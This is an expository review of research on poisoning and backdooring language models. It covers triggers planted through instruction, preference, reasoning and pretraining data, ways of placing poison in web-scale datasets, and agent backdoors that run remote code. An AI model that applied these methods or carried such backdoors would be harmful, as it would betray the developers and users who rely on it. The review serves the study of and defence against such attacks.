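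*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, first released by Yan, Yadav and colleagues in 2023, used the same trick for a narrower purpose, to make a model slant its answers on one topic and behave normally on everything else. As Das and colleagues describe the method, the attacker collects requests about the topic, adds an instruction to each (for example, to describe a politician negatively), gets answers from a strong model, and pairs those answers with the original requests. With 52 such examples, or 0.1% of the training data, the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%.

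Neither of these methods uses the target model. The attacker needs a topic, a way to get data into the dataset, and a chatbot, which provides most of the necessary skill.

### What a tuned trigger adds

Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, had the attacker search for the trigger with gradients. If the attacker swaps a trigger token with embedding $e$ for one with embedding $e'$, the loss on the attacker's chosen answer changes by roughly

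$$(e'-e)^\top\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$$

The attacker uses the gradient of the loss to shortlist the token swaps that should lower the loss most, tries them on the model, keeps the best one and repeats. This requires access to the weights of the target model or a surrogate. Poisoning 40 of 4,000 examples reduced the models' performance by around 80%.

Triggers that nobody tuned also work with few poisoned examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned randomly chosen refusals by adding a fixed everyday phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples, or less than 0.4% of the dataset) was enough to make the trained model comply with more than 90% of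 harmful requests that contained the phrase. The model almost never complied with harmful requests that lacked it.

The tasks and models differ, so comparing 40 tuned examples with 90 untuned ones doesn't show how many examples tuning saves. But an attacker who can place 90 examples has little to gain from tuning the trigger. The number of poisoned examples may also matter more than their share of the data, since in fine-tuning experiments the number needed has stayed nearly constant as the clean data grew.

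*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* compared four simple triggers: the formatting of the answer options, rare tokens, invisible characters, and AI as the topic. The researchers poisoned 5% of a set of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the set. The attack's success rate ranged from 86% with invisible characters to 99% with AI as the topic.

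The choice of trigger mattered more when the data was paraphrased before training. Developers often use a language model to paraphrase existing examples into new training data. When three commercial models did this, the rare tokens disappeared and the invisible characters survived in less than 1% of cases. The formatting and the topic survived in more than 99% of cases and still gave success rates above 99% after training. A paraphrase preserves what the text is about, so it keeps the topic but not an odd string of characters. An attacker could predict this without knowing anything about the model.

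The same experiments suggest that an attack works better when the poisoned examples vary. In one task, the model judged whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral, and the attacker wanted it to call anything about AI negative. With 100 different poisoned texts among 10,000 examples, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. In another version, the developer built the training set by repeating or paraphrasing a smaller set that contained 50 poisoned texts. The model then saw about 200 poisoned examples, but the attack succeeded less than 8% of the time. On MMLU, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time with four paraphrases of each of 50 poisoned questions, and 56% of the time with four exact copies of each. To vary the examples, the attacker only has to write more of them, which a chatbot can do. These figures come from one training run per configuration, though gaps this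 wide are unlikely to be noise.

### Getting a developer to use the data

A poisoned dataset has no effect until a developer trains on it. Developers look for data that raises their scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and two studies from 2026 use this preference to get developers to train on poisoned data.

In the benchmark study, each attack had to plant a backdoor and raise the model's score. The researchers tried 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, using models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and poisoning 2% to 10% of the data. The score rose in all 30, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs containing the trigger. When the attacker supplied only training data and did not change the test, the gains ranged from 2 points on MMLU to 37 points on a test of whether models needlessly refuse harmless requests.

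Those gains came from the clean examples around the poison, since in this scenario the gain shrank as the researchers raised the poison share. An attacker who wants a dataset adopted this way has to assemble thousands of good examples, which is closer to data curation than to hacking. The researchers didn't test whether developers would adopt such a dataset, a choice that also depends on reputation and cost.

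Other scenarios assumed a cheating or careless developer. If a developer trains on the test questions, whoever wrote the test can poison the model. An attacker who controls both the training set and the test can build in a shortcut, such as an instruction whose exact wording reveals the right answer. The model learns the shortcut and scores 99% or more on two of the three tests, and the developer concludes that the data is excellent.

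Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, attacked the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Developers teach this skill partly with public collections of worked reasoning, and one popular collection gets about 76,000 downloads a month. Each example has a question $q$, a chain of reasoning $c$ and a final answer $r$. The attacker changes only the reasoning in $p$ of the $m$ examples:

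$$D_{\mathrm{poisoned}}=\{(q_i,c_i^{*},r_i)\}_{i=1}^{p}\;\cup\;\{(q_j,c_j,r_j)\}_{j=p+1}^{m}$$

The attacker leaves the questions unchanged and the answers correct, and the altered reasoning $c^*$ still leads to those answers. None of the training questions are about the target subject. For instance, training a model on altered reasoning about organic chemistry can lead it to recommend a particular product when someone later asks about online privacy.

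Chaudhari and colleagues assume an attacker with limited knowledge, who knows that people fine-tune models on such collections of data. They tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and three kinds of goal: advertising, conceptual errors and insecure code. They report success rates above 70% on the target subjects, with gains of 10% to 15% on three reasoning benchmarks. They cite an earlier attack that used topics as triggers and kept the final answers clean, which succeeded only 5% to 15% of the time.

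This attack weakens an advantage that instruction data seemed to have over preference data. A reviewer can check a chemistry answer against the known solution, but the poisoned examples pass this check. To find the poison, the reviewer would have to read the reasoning, often thousands of tokens per example, and notice something that doesn't belong.

### Why similar poison did less in preference pairs

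In the benchmark study, poisoning 10% of the preference pairs used for DPO raised the share of answers hostile to AI from 1% to only 30% for Pythia-2.8B and 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer was hostile to AI, and the rejected one gave similar information without the hostility.

Both models had learned the poisoned preferences. After training, Pythia assigned the hostile answer a higher probability than its counterpart in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. However, the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' probabilities, so a model can reduce the loss by making the rejected answer much less likely, without making the hostile one common. The same prompt has countless other possible answers, most of which may be neutral. Instruction tuning, by contrast, raises the probability of the attacker's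 answer itself.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The researchers measured the learned preference on the same pairs they had used for training, so the models may have partly memorised them. The instruction-tuning test on the AI topic also used different models and an easier task. Its models had to pick a sentiment label, whereas those in the DPO test had to volunteer an opinion. In *PoisonBench*, poisoning only 3% of the pairs had much larger effects on some models trained with DPO. A success rate of 7% or 30% is therefore a poor guide to how safe DPO is in general.

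### When the builder is the attacker

The attackers so far want to poison the data without the developer noticing. Das and colleagues consider an attacker who is the developer, such as a company that fine-tunes an open model to disparage a politician and then shares it online. This attacker knows everything about the model and can poison as much of the data as they like.

In more than 1,000 evaluations, Das and colleagues compared attacks triggered by particular tokens with attacks triggered by a topic. One of the token attacks, EmbedX, uses white-box knowledge. It optimises a point in the model's embedding space until that point produces the wanted behaviour, then adjusts the embeddings of real words to match it. Another requires several trigger words to appear in different parts of the prompt at once. The topic attacks included the virtual prompt method of Yan and colleagues, which needs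 neither white-box knowledge nor a combination of trigger words. Both kinds of attack worked and largely preserved the model's general ability, but the topic attacks were generally better at producing negative bias, even compared with attacks that use the model's weights.

Neither kind was good at producing positive bias. In *Best-of-Venom*, praise was easier to plant than criticism, but that study counted how often a model mentioned a name favourably on unrelated prompts. Das and colleagues measured the tone of answers to questions already about the topic. Perhaps chatbots already describe most subjects in mildly favourable terms, which would leave an attacker less room to make the answers more positive.

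An attacker who builds the model mainly gains the freedom to use training data that nobody inspects. Das and colleagues also tested training answers that gave an ordinary reply followed by a biased one, hoping to entangle the two so that removing the bias would damage the model. An outsider could write such examples too, but they look odd, and a curator might throw them out. Two defences could remove the biases, but they require more computing or make the model less useful.

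### What later training does to the poison

Instruction tuning is usually followed by preference training. Sanderson and colleagues tested their backdoor in that stage too, using Anthropic's public preference data on harmless answers. They tried DPO and the older method, in which a reward model guides reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO. In both cases, the attacker used the same trigger in instruction tuning and preference training, and chose the poisoned examples at random.

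| Next stage | Poison in instruction data only | Poison in preference data only | Poison in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Near zero | 100% success, but only once 2% of pairs are poisoned | Near 100% with 0.5% of refusals and at most 1% of pairs |
| Reward model and PPO | Near zero | No meaningful success with 5% of pairs | The backdoor works with 2% of refusals and 5% of pairs |

In the first column, a backdoor that had worked more than 90% of the time vanished after ordinary training on clean preferences, which is good news for developers. But the last column shows that some form of it remained. Small amounts of poison at the second stage brought it back, though the same amounts did much less alone.

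The result for PPO fits Rando and Tramèr's finding that a corrupted reward model has little to reward if the language model hardly ever writes harmful answers. Poisoned instruction data supplies them whenever the trigger appears. (Rando and Tramèr did get a backdoor through with 5% of the preference data alone, on Llama 2. Sanderson and colleagues' failure to do so was on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, so the threshold may depend on the model or the set-up.)

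Sanderson and colleagues also argue that an attacker should split a fixed budget between the stages. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs reached high success faster than poisoning 1.5% of the pairs. The finding is stronger than it looks because the refusal dataset is much smaller, and 0.5% of it is only about 22 examples. If they trained on all of the roughly 42,500 pairs, the split attack used about 450 poisoned examples in total, while the attack on the pairs alone used about 640.

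To do this, an attacker needs access to two datasets, which may come from different suppliers, and has to know or guess that the developer will use both. A vendor that sells a developer both kinds of data would already have that access. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights.

### Training on checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards closes one of the attacker's ways in. A common algorithm for it is GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. The model writes $G$ answers to the same problem, a checker gives each a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to

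$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. No annotator chose between two answers, so an attacker has no preference label to flip. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it robust to poisoned preference data under their assumptions.

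However, the protection comes from the checker, and GRPO works with any source of reward. A developer who runs it with a reward model trained on human preferences is again exposed to false labels. Someone who supplies the problems can also give the checker wrong solutions or faulty tests.

The checker also detects only the errors it was built to detect. The altered reasoning in *Thought-Transfer* ends in correct answers, and a program with a hidden flaw can pass every test its developer wrote. Reinforcement learning on such tasks would give those outputs full reward. It might remove a bias planted earlier, as clean preference training did, but the reward would not specifically favor removing it.

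### When the base model matters

One kind of poisoning attack works mainly on a particular model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model answered with the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The trait generally didn't transfer between models with different base models.

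A short calculation shows why a shared base matters. Let teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change $\Delta_T=-\eta\nabla L_{\mathrm{trait}}(\theta_0)$, where $\eta>0$ and $L_{\mathrm{trait}}$ is a loss that is low when the model has the trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

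$$\Delta_S\propto J^\top J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T^\top\Delta_S\propto\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst perpendicular to that direction, and to first order its own $L_{\mathrm{trait}}$ can't rise. This holds for any input, including a request for numbers. The argument doesn't apply to a student with a different base, because its $J$ and weights are different. Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps on sampled text, so the calculation explains the experiment but doesn't guarantee its result.

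To exploit this, an attacker would have to know which base model the victim will train and be able to fine-tune a copy. Both are easy for a popular open model. An attacker could also fine-tune some commercial models, because their developers sell fine-tuning as a service without revealing the weights. Cloud and colleagues used such a service for part of their work. An attacker could not fine-tune a large company's next, unreleased model. The effect also seems fragile, since Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

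Knowing the target's base model lets an attacker hide the poison. A reviewer can, at least in principle, spot a slanted answer or a strange line of reasoning, but would find nothing to object to in a list of numbers. An attacker who is content with poison that a person could read does not need the right base model, because any competent model can learn from the meaning of the text.

### Poisoned data for coding agents

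A coding agent is a model that runs commands and edits files on its user's behalf, so a backdoor in one can do damage directly. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), security researchers at Microsoft, discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can trigger remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. This shows that the attack is possible, but it isn't evidence that criminals have hijacked a working agent this way. The related experiments on agents are also demonstrations, in which researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

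The experiments differ in how much the attacker has to control. Developers often train agents on records of earlier agents at work, and ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes how an attacker could poison those records without touching the dataset. The attacker hides instructions where an agent will find them while collecting data. The agent follows them and still finishes its main task, so the developer saves the whole record as a good example. A website owner could do this without knowing anything about the model that will later be trained on the record. An abstract on the site of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, reports that modifying 5% of the collected records was enough to make agents leak confidential information when a trigger appeared in a tool or web page.

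An attacker can also poison a model and upload it for others to build on. ServiceNow found that a backdoor in a base model survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, clean preference training suppressed a backdoor, but the two studies used different models, tasks and types of later training. A developer can't count on further training to remove a backdoor from a model of unknown origin.

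AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* shows how ordinary such a model can look. The author trained models to repair security flaws. They do this correctly in any project, but they also insert one extra line, harmless in this demonstration, when the code comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models recognise the kernel from file paths and coding style, not from a secret word. The author included other operating systems in the training so that the models would respond only to Linux, and says such a model is very simple to make.

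More elaborate attacks take more equipment. *Kerkoporta* (2026) plants a backdoor in two phases, first by fine-tuning on about 15,000 coding tasks and then by reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 more. It tests the backdoor in models with 4 and 9 billion weights, running inside the software that Claude Code, Codex and Pi use to connect a model to its tools. The second phase ran on four data-centre processors. An attacker can rent those, but must then persuade someone to install the resulting model. An attacker who contributes to a dataset the developer already uses doesn't have to do this.

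## Experiments on pretraining data

An outsider can add to pretraining data by publishing a web page. But one page is a tiny part of a dataset of trillions of tokens, the developer's filters may discard it, and later training may undo its effect on the model. Researchers have studied how outsiders can get text into the dataset and how much they need to influence the model.

### Getting text into a web-scale dataset

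*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to place content in a chosen dataset without guessing which pages a crawler will visit.

The first attack works on datasets that contain only web addresses, each with a caption or label, so each user must download the content separately. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put new content at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues checked ten image datasets of this kind. In each one, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images. Text datasets more often store the text itself, as Common Crawl does, so someone who buys an expired domain can change only what later crawls collect.

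The other method depends on timing. Wikipedia's editors reverse vandalism within a few minutes on average, so an edit made at a random moment will probably disappear before anyone copies the page for training. But Wikipedia makes its official copies by going through the articles in a predictable, publicly documented order. An attacker can work out to the minute when an article will be copied and edit it just before. The copy keeps the edit even if an editor removes it from the site soon after.

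Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite an estimate that an attacker could change 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for an early OLMo model, so the attacker could have poisoned about 0.27% of it. That share has shrunk as datasets have grown. In Dolma 3, the dataset behind the latest OLMo models, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents, so the attacker could poison about 0.004% of them.

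Both methods require the attacker to know how the maintainers collect the data, but the list of addresses and the copying schedule are public. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, which may not exist yet. A simple defence is for maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the content) beside each address, so that a changed file no longer matches. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets did this after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem. Wikipedia could also copy its articles in random order. Neither defence works against a page that already contained the poison when the crawler first found it.

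An attacker can also write on other people's pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a comment under an article would end up in a training set. The researchers didn't post on real sites. They took pages that Common Crawl had already collected, replaced existing comments with poisoned ones, and put the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

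$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

or about one in 750. Most of the failures are pages with no comments at all, which an attacker can skip. On pages that do have them, about one planted comment in 25 would reach the final dataset, provided that the site accepts it and the crawler returns. Advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, turned out to be useless for this purpose because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

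### What lasts through later training

Zhang and colleagues were the first to poison pretraining data and then check what effect remained in the finished chatbot. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison they had written, and then applied instruction tuning and DPO with clean data. They assumed that the attacker didn't know the architecture, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or the developer's chat format. The poison therefore imitated chats in five public formats, none of which matched the developer's.

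| Goal | Trigger | Result after instruction tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeat the text of the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Models with more than 1 billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Favour one product, or state a false comparison | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |
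| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

The attack may have failed at the last goal because it is the only one that safety training directly opposes. The trigger still often made the model's answers break down into nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full behaviour, and that a more capable model might learn it.

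Only the gibberish attack, the most effective of the four, was tested with smaller amounts of poison. It worked about as well with 0.01% of the data poisoned as with 0.1%, and it still clearly worked with 0.001%. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always 1 million tokens, and the experiment can't show whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data or a certain number of tokens.

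### A fixed share or a fixed number

The difference matters a great deal for the largest models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the question in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reports the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models trained on more data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Across all sizes, the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

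A poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the finished model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured this by the output's perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success because the text was visibly degraded at that point.

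The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The backdoor was about as strong in the 13-billion-parameter model as in the smallest, although the larger model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training in all the models.

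The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens on which the 600-million-weight model normally trained. If the attack needed that share at every model size, an attacker would need more documents for a larger dataset, but if it needs 250 documents at every size, the share shrinks as the dataset grows.

| Training tokens | Documents needed if the share must be 0.0035% | Share of the data if 250 documents are enough |
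|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (600 million weights) | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 40 billion (2 billion weights) | 830 | 0.001% |
| 140 billion (7 billion weights) | 2,900 | 0.0003% |
| 260 billion (13 billion weights) | 5,400 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion | 210,000 | 0.000004% |

The last row goes far beyond these experiments, but developers do pretrain on trillions of tokens. Under the fixed-share rule, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be safe from anyone who couldn't place hundreds of thousands of documents. Under the fixed-number rule, it would be no safer than a small model, and arguably less safe, because a developer who collects more of the web gives an attacker more places to put the same 250 documents.

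A simple calculation shows when each rule should hold. Suppose that training takes $T$ steps, with $k$ poisoned documents spread evenly among them. Each poisoned document strengthens the link between trigger and gibberish by $\eta$, and each step of clean training erases a small fraction $\lambda$ of the link. At the end of training, its strength is about

$$S\approx\eta k\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

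If clean training erases little, $\lambda T$ is small and the fraction is close to 1, so $S\approx\eta k$ and only the number of documents, $k$, matters. At $\lambda T=0.1$, for example, doubling the clean data weakens the link by about 5%. If clean training erases a lot, $S\approx\eta k/(\lambda T)$, which depends on the share, $k/T$. At $\lambda T=10$, doubling the clean data halves the strength of the link.

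A rare trigger should belong to the first case, since clean text hardly ever contains it and so training on that text does little to change what the model writes after it. But the calculation also implies that the fixed-number rule could fail on a large enough dataset. If larger models learn more from each document, $\eta$ also grows with model size and may hide some dilution. The extra runs at 600 million and 2 billion weights partly rule this out, because they varied the amount of clean data fourfold without changing the model's size.

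### Varying the mixture

Souly and colleagues ran tests that needed less compute on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, regardless of their share.

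The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples that training uses for a single update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text. This shouldn't hinder an outsider much, because a few hundred documents scattered through a huge dataset will rarely share a batch. With the learning rate (the size of each update) held constant, the model learned the backdoor about equally quickly a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end.

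Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors. The rate depended on how the poison had been mixed in, even among backdoors that all worked almost perfectly at first, but three cases were too few to find a pattern.

The fixed-number rule also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the dataset's size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. According to a formula they fitted to the results, this hundredfold increase raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from about 30 to about 34. They warn that other formulas might fit equally well. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

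The learning rate made much more difference. With 1,000 training examples, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned ones at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings can't predict exactly how many the attack will need, but can allow for this by placing several times the estimated number.

Clean data may help the attacker. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Qwen3-8B trained on only 5,000 poisoned examples didn't learn to answer in German when it saw a trigger. Even 100,000 poisoned examples alone produced the behaviour at most 4% of the time. The model needed clean examples in the mixture to learn it, which we wouldn't expect if an attack simply required a fixed share or a fixed number of poisoned examples.

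### How far the figure of 250 reaches

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow range of backdoors, don't know whether more complex behaviour takes more data, and did not assess whether the backdoors would survive realistic later training. The backdoors they tested in pretraining also produced fairly harmless behaviour, either gibberish or unexpected German. They chose these behaviours partly because they could measure them during pretraining. Testing whether a trigger stops a model from refusing requires a model that has already learned to refuse.

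Model size is another limit. The largest dataset was less than 3% of the 10 trillion tokens in the table's last row, and nobody appears to have repeated the main runs at a larger scale.

A small test of later training used the German backdoor. After fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the poisoned Pythia model almost never responded to the trigger. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. However, these examples taught the exact opposite of what the attacker wanted. Ordinary safety training does this for harmful requests, but a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write examples against it.

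Getting 250 suitable documents into the dataset may also be harder than it sounds. At the estimated success rate for comments, an attacker would have to post about 6,300. Those comments averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas the poisoned documents in the pretraining runs averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish, which a quality filter might remove. Paraphrasing the data before training is another obstacle, as it was for rare-token triggers in instruction data. In tests for *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, paraphrasing removed the gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

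In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and put the models through a complete training sequence. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned the models into coding agents with clean instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to run a command that downloads and executes a program from the attacker's website. The attacker knew nothing about the architecture, tokenizer or later training.

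Some of the poisoned documents were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary technical prose, such as forum answers and change logs, that stated the connection between the trigger and the command as fact. The trigger was either a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it, or a file path containing a particular company's name, which occurs naturally on that company's computers. The table shows how often the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries.

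| Trigger | Factual prose | Sample conversations |
|---|---|---|
| File paths with the company's name | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Factual prose worked far better and is also easier for an outsider to write, because it doesn't require guessing the developer's conversation format. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training replaces a learned way of responding but contains nothing that would correct a false belief. The success rates are higher than they would be for single attempts, since 92.7% over 32 tries is compatible with a chance of only 8% per try. That may be enough for an attacker who needs one success among many users. The attack also worked better on larger models. With factual prose and the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in the larger two, although all three had trained on the same amount of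 poison.

With less poison, the attack rarely worked. At 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents, the largest model ran the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts. The gibberish backdoor needed only a tenth as many documents. Hu and colleagues tested these small amounts only with the rare string, the weaker trigger, and trained one model for each. So 250 documents are probably too few for this kind of attack at these model sizes, but the number needed with the better trigger is unknown.

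### Bias without a trigger

A company that wants favourable mentions needs no trigger, and its poisoned text can look like ordinary praise. But a bias without a trigger should be harder to instill than a backdoor if clean text about the same subject counteracts it.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested poison made of short questions and answers that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion weights and were trained on about 40 tokens per weight. Each test compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences, one praising the favoured company and one identical except that the names were swapped. Clean models gave the sentence praising the favoured company the higher probability 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate.

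| Model size | Poison share | Rise after pretraining | Rise after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the pretraining experiments, bias seems to depend more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their share of the data. At a share of 0.001%, the largest model saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, and its bias was nearly four times as large. The 65-million-weight model at 0.01% and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001% both saw roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens and had similar biases, although the larger model had trained on 11 times as much clean text. Perhaps the web contains so few direct comparisons of any two companies that clean text does little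 to counter the bias. However, a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a general rule.

Clean instruction tuning then removed most of the bias, especially in the larger models. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a question and answer, which makes it harder to filter out, no bias remained in the 1.3-billion-weight model. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which false or commercial preferences survived both instruction tuning and DPO. The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues used less per comparison. They spread 100 million tokens over 100 comparisons, about 1 million for each, while the 1.3-billion-weight model at a 0.1% poisoning rate was trained on about 50 million tokens for a single comparison. The two teams used different instruction data, so whether the bias survives may depend on how the developer does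 instruction tuning, which an outsider can't choose.

Testing only for the planted claim can miss the damage. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes models trained on posts with a false count of people charged with deliberately lighting fires, 183 instead of 24. As training continued, the false number became rare, falling from 22 of 48 replies to 3. But when the researchers checked the replies against thresholds of 50 and 100, the number on the wrong side rose from 78 of 96 to 86. The models still tended to overstate the count, even though they rarely repeated the exact figure. Models trained on neutral text were also wrong in 68 of 96 cases, so the false posts account for only part of the errors.

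An attacker who wants to damage a model's general ability needs far more text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity followed

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the share matters, because clean text keeps teaching the model the very patterns that the corrupted text disrupts. Halder and colleagues had to use larger shares than in studies of backdoors to see the effect.

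Text can also shift a model's alignment when nobody intends an attack. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of writing about AI. More documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while more about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced these effects but didn't remove them. Descriptions of how AI systems behave can therefore influence a model's general conduct, and anyone can write them without technical knowledge. The result doesn't show that a lone writer could change a commercial model's behavior, because the documents were synthetic and the researchers deliberately increased their number.

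### What gradients add

All of these attackers wrote their poison by hand or had a chatbot write it, but Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) computed theirs in *Winter Soldier*. They wanted a model to give a secret response $s$ to a secret prompt $q$ without either appearing in the training data. They meant the method to let a dataset's owner use the secret to prove that someone had trained on the data, but an attacker could use it to plant something harmful.

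The method searches for a text $x$ that changes the weights in the same direction as the secret itself would:

$$\max_{x}\;\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\big[-\log p_\theta(s\mid q)\big],\;\nabla_\theta\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big]\Big)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a text, and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. Bouaziz and colleagues computed these gradients on a surrogate they had pretrained on at least 20 billion tokens, then trained new models from scratch on data containing the resulting texts. Even when these texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, a model with 1.4 billion weights ranked the secret response among its most likely continuations far more often than by chance.

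This takes a lot of work, and the attacker has to know the victim's tokenizer and architecture and have a model trained in a similar way. The attacker's model doesn't have to be the same size as the victim's. Texts calculated on the 1.4-billion-weight model worked better against a model with 135 million weights than texts calculated on a model of that smaller size. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test whether the texts would work with a different tokenizer.

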